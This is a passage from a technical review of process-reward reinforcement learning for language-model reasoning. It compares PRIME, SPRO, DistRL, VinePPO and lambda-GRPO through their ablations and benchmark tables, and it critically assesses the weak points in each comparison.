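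Cui and colleagues also varied the size of the PRM while training Qwen2.5-7B-Base. The average over six mathematics benchmarks was 32.0% with a 3-billion-parameter PRM, 32.6% with 7 billion and 31.8% with 14 billion. In the ProcessBench experiments, ordinary log-ratio rewards located errors much better with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model than with a 0.6-billion one. If that trend held between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and if locating errors helped the policy, the largest PRM should have produced the highest average. But nobody measured how well these three PRMs locate errors.

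The choice of loss for the PRM also made almost no difference. After 96 iterations, the average was 32.4% with DPO and 32.3% with cross-entropy, and the researchers chose cross-entropy because it needs less memory. They acknowledge that cross-entropy can't reach its minimum of 0 with a log-ratio reward, but argue that this only shifts the rewards of all answers to a problem by the same amount, and that the shift cancels when PRIME compares the answers. With a per-token baseline, the shift cancels exactly only if the answers have the same length.

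### Four reinforcement-learning algorithms

The next ablation added PRIME's token rewards to four algorithms. REINFORCE uses the reward without subtracting a baseline. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. PPO trains a separate model to predict the value at each token. The table gives the average over the seven benchmarks after 240 iterations, with the recalculated figure for RLOO.

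| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only | Outcome rewards and PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

PRIME scored higher in 24 of the 28 comparisons across four algorithms and seven benchmarks. It tied in two, both on AIME, and scored lower in two, both with GRPO. The comparisons are not independent, because they share test problems and come from only eight training runs. Still, a gain with all four algorithms is hard to attribute to chance alone, and it supports PRIME better than the single main run does.

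The experiment supports the claim that adding log-ratio rewards to the outcome reward helps. But each gain combines the effects of everything PRIME adds, including the whole-answer score R(y). An explicit ORM trained on the same labels to give one extra score per answer might have produced the same improvement, and the table has no such run.

It is also unclear how much weight the token rewards carried relative to the outcome term, because Cui and colleagues don't report the size of either during training. The printed GRPO formula divides each token reward by the standard deviation of the answers' per-token averages. For a 1,000-token answer whose average lies one standard deviation above the group's, the log-ratio rewards would add up to 1,000 at the first token, against about 1 for the outcome term, unless the discount reduces them. RLOO has no such division, and at a beta of 0.05 the totals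 may be small.

### Sampled values instead of learned ones

VinePPO estimates the prefix value at a point in an answer by sampling continuations from there and averaging their results. These values come directly from checked outcomes, so VinePPO needs no reward model. Cui and colleagues compared it with PRIME in the second version of their paper, using the 1.1-billion-parameter model RhoMath on MATH problems.

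PRIME scored higher than VinePPO on MATH-500 at all six checkpoints, by 0.3 to 1.0 points, and finished at 18.8% to VinePPO's 18.4%. The final gap was two problems out of 500, so the two methods were effectively equal in accuracy. PRIME was about eleven times faster, taking 1.22 hours compared with 13.94 for VinePPO.

If accurate step credit were a big advantage in this setting, VinePPO should have clearly beaten PRIME, since it has the better estimates. They may have tied because PRIME's learned values are about as good as the sampled ones, or because the policy does not benefit much from good values on problems of this kind. A run of the same model with outcome rewards only would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison does not include one.

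### Starting from a base model

Cui and colleagues also applied PRIME directly to base models without fine-tuning them first, following the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base overtook the instruction-tuned version on the mathematics benchmarks within 32 iterations, and the one trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Base did so within 16. Progress levelled off after about 50 iterations, possibly because the policy's answers became less varied.

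These runs show that the PRM needs neither separate training nor a fine-tuned starting point. No control run used outcome rewards only, so the speed could come entirely from the outcome reward. The same limitation applies to a run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already reasons at length. PRIME raised its average from 48.9% to 52.0% in 330 iterations. Cui and colleagues compared this run with DeepScaleR, an earlier project that trained the same model with outcome rewards. After DeepScaleR's first stage of 1,040 iterations, the model scored 33.9% on AIME, against 32.1% for PRIME. The two runs differ in length, and the researchers had to estimate DeepScaleR's training curve from a published picture.

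### Reward or baseline

In the most informative ablation for the token rewards, Cui and colleagues added the same implicit PRM to REINFORCE as either a value model or a reward model. They also tried PPO's ordinary value model, which has an added output layer. With γ at 1 and o(y) as the outcome reward, the advantages and the averages over seven benchmarks are as follows.

| Use of the PRM | Advantage of token t | Average |
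|---|---|---|
| None (REINFORCE) | o(y) | 36.0 |
| None, with an ordinary value model (PPO) | o(y) − V(y₁…yₜ₋₁) | 35.8 |
| As a value model | o(y) − Qₜ₋₁ | 36.7 |
| As a reward model | o(y) + R(y) − Qₜ₋₁ | 37.8 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better as reward models than as value models, but the last two rows differ only by R(y), which is the same for every token of an answer. The differences in advantage between tokens are therefore identical in both, so the extra 1.1 points in the last row come from the whole-answer score, not from better information about which tokens matter.

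The value version's lead over plain REINFORCE is fragile because it comes from AIME, where the value version solved five problems (16.7%) and REINFORCE solved two (6.7%). On the other six benchmarks, the value version averaged almost a point lower than REINFORCE. The reward version beat REINFORCE on all six and tied with it on AIME.

Part of the benefit of R(y) here may also be specific to REINFORCE. Without a baseline, a wrong answer has an advantage of 0, so the policy learns nothing from it. A negative R(y) lowers the probability of the wrong answer, as RLOO would have done anyway.

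A fifth version would complete the comparison by using o(y) + R(y) as the advantage of every token. It keeps the whole-answer score but drops the running total, so the gap between it and the reward version would measure the value of splitting the reward into tokens. Cui and colleagues don't report this run, which would need no new labels or models and only a small change to the advantage code.

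## Later training runs and comparisons with outcome-only reward

Cui and colleagues ran all the comparisons in the previous section. Other groups have since compared PRIME to GRPO with outcome rewards only. PRIME did slightly better on some models and no better on others. These groups were testing their own methods, so they had little reason to tune PRIME for the best result.

### Process rewards from the policy itself

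PRIME trains a policy and a PRM and keeps a third language model as the reference. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPRO, which has no PRM and takes the process reward from the policy's own log-ratio against its starting checkpoint. Training on outcomes makes the text of successful answers more probable, so this ratio reflects which text has led to successful answers so far. Wu and colleagues drop the PRM partly to save memory and time. They also cite the report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as listing PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts.

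They argue from theory that a log-ratio reward is more accurate the closer the trained model is to the best policy. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards the best policy, so the policy should give better rewards than a separately trained PRM. If the PRM were closer to the best policy, it would also solve problems better and could replace the policy. But in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, DPO training made a model better at choosing among answers and worse at solving problems, so a separate PRM can judge answers better than the policy even if it solves problems less well.

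SPRO's advantage for token t is

Aₜ = (o(y) − m)/s + Qₜ − Q̄ₜ,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome rewards in the group, Qₜ is the running total up to and including token t, and Q̄ₜ is the average running total of the group's answers at the same position. Answers that have already ended drop out of this average. If only one answer gets as far as token 900, its process term there is 0, so it gains nothing from being longer. The comparison goes by token position, not by steps in the reasoning. Token 150 may fall in the setup of one answer and in the last line of another.

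Qₜ is the total reward before token t plus the token's own reward, β log(p/p₀). The earlier total acts as a baseline and cancels on average, as in PRIME, leaving only the token's own reward. SPRO therefore makes tokens more likely if the policy already writes them more often than the starting model did, and less likely if it writes them less often.

Suppose the starting model continues the ticket problem's expansion "3c +" with "15" 70% of the time and "5" 30% of the time, and beta is 1. If training has moved the policy to 80% and 20%, "15" earns +0.134 and "5" earns −0.405, so the process term reinforces the correct token. But if a few unlucky batches have moved the policy to 60% and 40%, "15" earns −0.154 and "5" earns +0.288. The process term now favours the mistake, and the outcome term has to overcome it. The derivation of log-ratio rewards charged the policy for moving away from the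 reference model, whereas this term pays it for doing so. (This analysis ignores PPO's limits on each update and the filter on problems.)

An ablation by Wu and colleagues is consistent with this concern. When they used the policy's log-ratio token by token and pooled the rewards in a group as PRIME does, accuracy fell from 35.6% at step 120 to 11.4% at step 160. With running totals but no comparison by position, accuracy held until about step 400 and then fell to 11.1%. Only the full method lasted to step 596 without collapsing, with an accuracy of 39.9%.

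Wu and colleagues compared SPRO with GRPO and PRIME using the Eurus-2 reinforcement-learning problems. The runs in the table's first row started from Eurus-2-7B-SFT, the same starting model Cui and colleagues used. All figures are average accuracies.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO, outcome only | PRIME | SPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-SFT, 432 steps | 27.6 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 36.6 |
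| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 224 steps | 20.4 | 21.0 | 20.9 | 22.4 |

PRIME leads GRPO by 1.1 points in the first row and trails by 0.1 in the second. It did much worse here than in its original run, where it averaged 41.0% on the same seven benchmarks after only 240 iterations. The GRPO baseline was lower too, at 32.3% against 36.1%, so the differences between the two training setups matter more than the choice of reward.

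SPRO's headline gains of 12.9% over GRPO and 7.2% over PRIME are relative, and amount to 4.4 and 2.6 percentage points. They come from a separate comparison on six benchmarks that uses each method's highest score. In the first row of the table, almost half of SPRO's lead over PRIME comes from OlympiadBench, where SPRO solved 39.1% of the problems and PRIME solved 29.0%.

SPRO also needed only 15% of PRIME's GPU hours to reach the same accuracy. This figure depends on how efficiently PRIME runs. Wu and colleagues measured 1,068 seconds per step for PRIME and 272 for GRPO, so PRIME took almost four times as long. Cui and colleagues had found that PRIME took 28% longer than RLOO. SPRO took 228 seconds, less than GRPO, because its answers were shorter, averaging 685 tokens on MATH-500 against 927 for GRPO. Wu and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to the feedback at every token, but they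 did not check whether the tokens with high process rewards were the useful ones.

### Updating tokens that the policy did not sample

Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of the tokens that the policy wrote. A log-ratio reward can score any token in the vocabulary, because both models in the ratio already compute a probability for every possible next token. Gao and colleagues use this in DistRL, which adds a second update to GRPO.

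The first update applies to the sampled token. Its advantage is GRPO's outcome term plus a discounted sum of the token rewards from that token to the end of the response. The second update applies to every token to which the current policy gives a probability of at least 10%, sampled or not. Each of these candidates gets its log-ratio reward, with the current policy as the reference model, weighted by the candidate's probability. The second update counts a tenth as much as the first. The rewards come from IPVRM, the reward model trained on the outcome label at every prefix.

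Suppose the policy gives "15" a probability of 70% and "5" a probability of 25%, and writes "5". The reward model gives them 80% and 15%. The log-ratios before scaling are +0.134 for "15" and −0.511 for "5". DistRL raises the probability of "15" and lowers that of "5", although no sampled answer contained "15".

If the second update covered the whole vocabulary, it would be a gradient step that reduces the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model, so the policy would learn to imitate the reward model's writing. Seen this way, the method depends on the reward model generating good text at each token, and implicit PRMs are often poor at generating text. The threshold limits the risk. In the count mentioned earlier, positions had an average of 1.33 candidates, which together held 96% of the probability, so the update has little to change at most positions.

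This reading may also explain why the choice of reference model mattered for DistRL. Using the fixed starting model instead of the current policy as the reference lowered average accuracy from 16.7% to 15.2% on Qwen3-0.6B and from 4.8% to 3.8% on Llama-3.2-1B. When the current policy is the reference, the second update shrinks to zero once the policy matches the reward model, but with the fixed reference it continues to change the policy past that point. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the drop to noisier estimates when the reference is far from the current policy. PRIME had shown almost no difference between the two references, but it scores only sampled tokens.

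### Eight runs on four small models

Gao and colleagues trained four base models with each method, sampling four answers per problem. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem. Q-RM is the explicit token-level reward model from the earlier comparisons.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 11.6 | 28.7 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
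| GRPO, outcome rewards only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| SPRO | 15.3 | 35.3 | 4.4 | 8.6 |
| REINFORCE with Q-RM | 13.7 | 33.4 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| GRPO with the DPO log-ratio | 14.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| GRPO with IPVRM | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| DistRL with IPVRM | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

PRIME scores 0.7 and 0.9 points higher than outcome-only GRPO on the Qwen models and 0.3 and 0.6 points lower on the Llama models. The DPO log-ratio also scores higher on two models and lower on two. GRPO with IPVRM scores higher on all four, though by only 0.1 points on Llama-3.2-3B.

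These are single training runs. Gao and colleagues fixed only the seed for the order of the training data, because the software that samples the answers is not deterministic. Two runs with the same settings will therefore differ, which is a reason to repeat them. Chance in sampling the test answers alone could move each average by up to about half a point, and differences between training runs add to that, so the gaps between PRIME and GRPO are too small to show which is better.

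The Llama results are particularly weak evidence. Outcome-only GRPO raised the two Llama models by just 0.6 and 0.5 points, so there was hardly any learning for a process reward to speed up. PRIME and SPRO both left Llama-3.2-3B worse than before training.

Gao and colleagues also had a stake in the result. They tuned the weight of DistRL's second update on validation data but took the settings for the competing reward models from the original publications.

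### When a process reward does harm

In a separate test, Gao and colleagues used an ordinary implicit PRM with GRPO. On Qwen3-0.6B the average was 13.3%, 1.2 points below GRPO with outcome rewards alone. On Llama-3.2-1B it was 4.5%, slightly above the outcome-only average. Cui and colleagues had found that the same kind of reward improved results with all four of their algorithms, including GRPO.

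The scaling of the token rewards may explain the loss. Gao and colleagues standardise these rewards across the answers to each problem, so even small or unreliable rewards end up with a standard deviation of 1. The advantage then adds up the rewards of later tokens. If the discount is 0.95, a common value, and the rewards are pure noise, this sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2, compared with 1 for the outcome term. A poor reward model could therefore outweigh the outcome term at most tokens. This is an inference from the formulas, and a run that varied the weight of the token rewards would test it.

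On Qwen3-0.6B, DistRL's second update added 1.4 points to the ordinary implicit PRM, 0.1 to the DPO log-ratio and 0.4 to IPVRM. On Qwen3-8B it added 1.4 points to IPVRM. Gao and colleagues also found that, in the policy's training answers on Qwen3-0.6B, the average log-ratio per token rose from −0.181 to −0.140 with DistRL, while the share of correct answers rose from 23.0% to 23.5%. That share rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the other three models. The policy moved towards answers that the reward model scores higher, as expected from the imitation argument.

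### The collapse of an updated reward model

Cui and colleagues found that a frozen reward model gets worse during training and that updating it solves the problem. But when Gao and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B as the policy, the accuracy of the updated IPVRM quickly fell to about chance, and the policy did worse than with a frozen reward model.

The cause was label imbalance. Only 7 to 8% of this policy's training answers were correct, so with four answers per problem, at most 31% of problems could have a correct one. Gao and colleagues sampled 512 problems per batch and kept 256, favouring those with both correct and incorrect answers, but too few problems had both to fill the batch. A reward model trained almost entirely on incorrect answers can lower its loss by lowering every score, without learning much about how correct and incorrect answers differ.

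Gao and colleagues corrected this in two ways. They added the log-odds of the problem's success rate μ to the score, as described earlier, and they weighted each correct answer by 1 − μ and each incorrect answer by μ in the loss. If one answer in four is correct, it has a weight of 0.75, and the three incorrect ones have 0.25 each, for the same total. If all four are wrong, their weight is 0 and the reward model learns nothing from them.

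Either balancing correction alone prevented the collapse, and the two together worked best. On Qwen3-0.6B, DistRL with IPVRM averaged 15.4% without the corrections and 16.7% with them, while DistRL with the ordinary implicit PRM averaged 14.7% without them. Of IPVRM's 2.0-point lead, 0.7 points come with the new training objective and 1.3 with the balancing. Balancing might close much of the gap for the ordinary implicit PRM, but nobody reported that combination. Without balancing, IPVRM's 15.4% is also about level with PRIME's 15.2%.

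This weakens what would otherwise be the best evidence that locating errors helps in training. On Qwen3-0.6B, the three log-ratio reward models rank in the same order on ProcessBench as in GRPO training, with IPVRM first (16.3% in training), DPO second (14.0%) and cross-entropy last (13.3%). But they also rank in that order in best-of-N selection, so the policy could be benefiting from better scores for whole answers. Q-RM may be a counterexample, since it finds errors almost as well as IPVRM, yet the policy trained with it averaged only 13.7%. However, that run used REINFORCE instead of GRPO, which could also explain the lower score.

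### Step credit without a reward model

Outcome-only GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, but it can still distinguish between steps when answers in a group begin with the same words, as Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. This makes it a stronger baseline than the uniform advantage suggests.

Suppose four answers to the ticket problem share step 1 word for word. Two expand the bracket correctly and reach 10 dollars. The other two write the same faulty expansion, but one of them corrects it later. Three of the four answers are correct, so the average outcome is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73.

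The tokens of step 1 occur in the same context in all four answers, so the four updates to their probabilities add up to about 0 (3 × 0.58 − 1.73). The correct expansion gets +0.58 from each of its two answers. The faulty expansion gets +0.58 from the answer that recovers and −1.73 from the one that fails, an average of −0.58. So the update raises the probability of the correct expansion, lowers that of the faulty one and leaves that of step 1 unchanged, without any model having scored the steps.

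In general, GRPO's update is the same as if each shared stretch of text were rewarded with the average outcome of the answers that contain it. That average estimates the prefix value from sampled continuations, like the soft estimate in *Math-Shepherd* but without extra computation. The proof assumes that every token counts equally in the loss and that the policy takes only one training step per batch. PRIME takes several steps per batch, so the equality is approximate in its case.

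This credit is limited because once an answer's text is unique, every later token gets that answer's own outcome. In the example, all of the failed answer's text after the faulty expansion gets −1.73, including any correct arithmetic. The reward also measures how a prefix's value compares with the group's average, not how much a step changes that value. Prefixes must also match word for word, so "Expanding the bracket" and "Multiplying out" count as different beginnings even if the algebra is the same.

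Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO on mathematics problems, sampling answers in groups of six and groups of 36. At least two answers shared a beginning in all but 12 of the 6,700 groups of six and in all 1,100 groups of 36. But opening with the same word is enough to count. A better measure is the share of an answer's tokens that occur in a common beginning, which grew sharply as the policy's accuracy levelled off and its answers became more alike.

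They also identified a weakness in this hidden credit. Suppose three answers in a group of six share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three each score 0.5. The shared opening averages 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so GRPO lowers its probability even though the best answer began that way. The push is also three times as strong as it would be if only one answer contained the opening. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides the loss at each token by the number of answers that share the same text through that token.

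Policy-gradient methods estimate the average effect of an update by counting common openings more often than rare ones, so this division means λ-GRPO no longer follows the gradient of expected reward exactly. It gives rare openings more influence, which may help the policy explore. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 51.8% on five benchmarks before training. Without a KL penalty, it averaged 48.4% after GRPO and 55.8% after λ-GRPO. With the penalty, it averaged 53.9% after GRPO and 57.4% after λ-GRPO. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 1.6 points higher with λ-GRPO than with GRPO without the penalty, and 0.2 points lower with it. These results also appear to come from single runs, and two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems.

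A learned process reward has to add something beyond the credit that shared wording already provides. It could recognise the same mistake phrased differently in two answers, or apply what it learned on one problem to another. The earlier paraphrase experiments raise doubts about the first, because log-ratio rewards depend heavily on wording. Sampling more answers per problem should also increase the credit from shared wording, since more answers will overlap. In Cui and colleagues' test with 16 answers per problem, PRIME kept its lead over the outcome-only run, which is some evidence that it adds something beyond this overlap.

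### Preferences and conversations

In mathematics, a program can check every new answer. When people's preferences define a good answer, training usually relies on a fixed reward model, and updating it would require new human judgements. *DPO Meets PPO*, by Zhong and colleagues, applies log-ratio rewards to this setting in a method called Reinforced Token Optimization. Wu and colleagues describe the method as training a separate model to generate implicit rewards for reinforcement learning.

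Wu and colleagues tested SPRO with a fixed reward model in place of the answer checker, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from a data set about helpful and harmless answers. On 300 new prompts, GPT-4o preferred the answer from SPRO in 64.3% of cases and the one from GRPO in 17.0%, and judged the rest equal. The margin is impressive, but a fixed reward model and a language-model judge can favour the same style, and no people judged the answers.

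*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* uses multi-turn conversations in which a larger language model plays the user. In the tutoring task, the user reveals a mathematics problem gradually, and the model must ask for the missing information. In the writing task, the model drafts a document that the user has in mind. In the medical task, it questions a patient before making a diagnosis and a recommendation. The model receives a score between 0 and 1 only at the end of each conversation.

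The researchers start from PRIME's reward model and add up the token rewards within each turn, because the token rewards were unstable. On 400 fixed conversations, they recorded every reward during training and compared it with its average over the last 70 steps. The ranking of the turns settled quickly, while the ranking of the tokens took much longer. In one tutoring conversation, the high scores moved among words such as "with" and "please" from one training step to the next. A sum is steadier than its parts when their errors are partly independent, so summing alone explains some of the difference, and a ranking that settles early can still be wrong.

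A second version normalises the turn rewards by dividing the true outcome among the turns. Turn k gets a share proportional to exp(Sₖ/η), where Sₖ is the turn's sum of token rewards and η controls how unequal the shares are. Suppose a conversation scores 0.8, its three turns have sums of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2, and η is 1. The shares are 49%, 30% and 22%, so the turns receive 0.39, 0.24 and 0.17. Unlike log-ratio rewards, these add up to the true outcome. But if the outcome is 0, every turn gets 0, so the rewards give no information about which turn went wrong. This applies to most conversations in the tutoring task, where the policies solved about 30% of problems.

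The table gives the scores of a 3-billion-parameter policy after training. Each score is the task result minus a penalty of about 5 points per 1,000 tokens written.

| Task and algorithm | Outcome only | Token rewards (PRIME) | Turn sums | Normalised turn sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, PPO | 20.1 | 14.9 | 21.5 | 23.4 |
| Tutoring, RLOO | 21.8 | 21.5 | 26.1 | 29.3 |
| Tutoring, GRPO | 21.4 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 26.8 |
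| Writing, PPO | 36.4 | 29.8 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| Writing, RLOO | 35.3 | 37.2 | 39.1 | 39.6 |
| Writing, GRPO | 37.3 | 34.0 | 39.9 | 37.9 |
| Medical, PPO | 54.8 | 49.7 | 54.9 | 59.4 |
| Medical, RLOO | 61.2 | 55.9 | 63.5 | 66.1 |
| Medical, GRPO | 61.7 | 53.1 | 63.1 | 68.7 |

Token rewards did worse than outcome-only reward in seven of the nine comparisons, by up to 8.5 points, while both turn-based versions did better in all nine. All three methods' reward models ranked whole conversations about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.5 to 0.75 against the true outcome. The difference in training therefore seems to come from how the methods divide the score, an effect that PRIME's own ablations could not isolate.

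With RLOO and GRPO, the plain turn sums raised the tutoring score only by shortening messages. Accuracy stayed the same as in the outcome-only runs, at 29.1% and 26.4%. The researchers also split the outcome among the turns at random, which gives no information about individual turns. With RLOO and GRPO, this changed the score by between −3.0 and +2.2 points, so a gain of one or two points in the table means little. The normalised version's gains are harder to dismiss because they exceed 4 points in six of the nine comparisons.

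The policy doesn't control the user's replies here. Proposition 3.1 still holds, because both language models face the same user and the probabilities of the replies cancel in the ratio. But the soft value averages over the user's replies as well as the model's own text, and at a small beta it gives most weight to the most favorable replies. A vague question could score well because a very helpful user would answer it fully.

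The researchers also compared the turn rewards with human judgement. Three experts read 32 of the conversations and agreed on the best and worst turn in each. The turn sums matched 47 of these 64 choices and the normalised version matched 48. Random guessing would match about 16, and Gemini 3.0 Pro, a strong general model, matched 58. Few other tests compare a log-ratio reward with people's views of the parts of an answer. A rule that always names the first turn as the best would be a useful further baseline, because the first reply is often where the model can ask for missing information. In the researchers' example, the first turn ranked highest from step 20 of training onwards.
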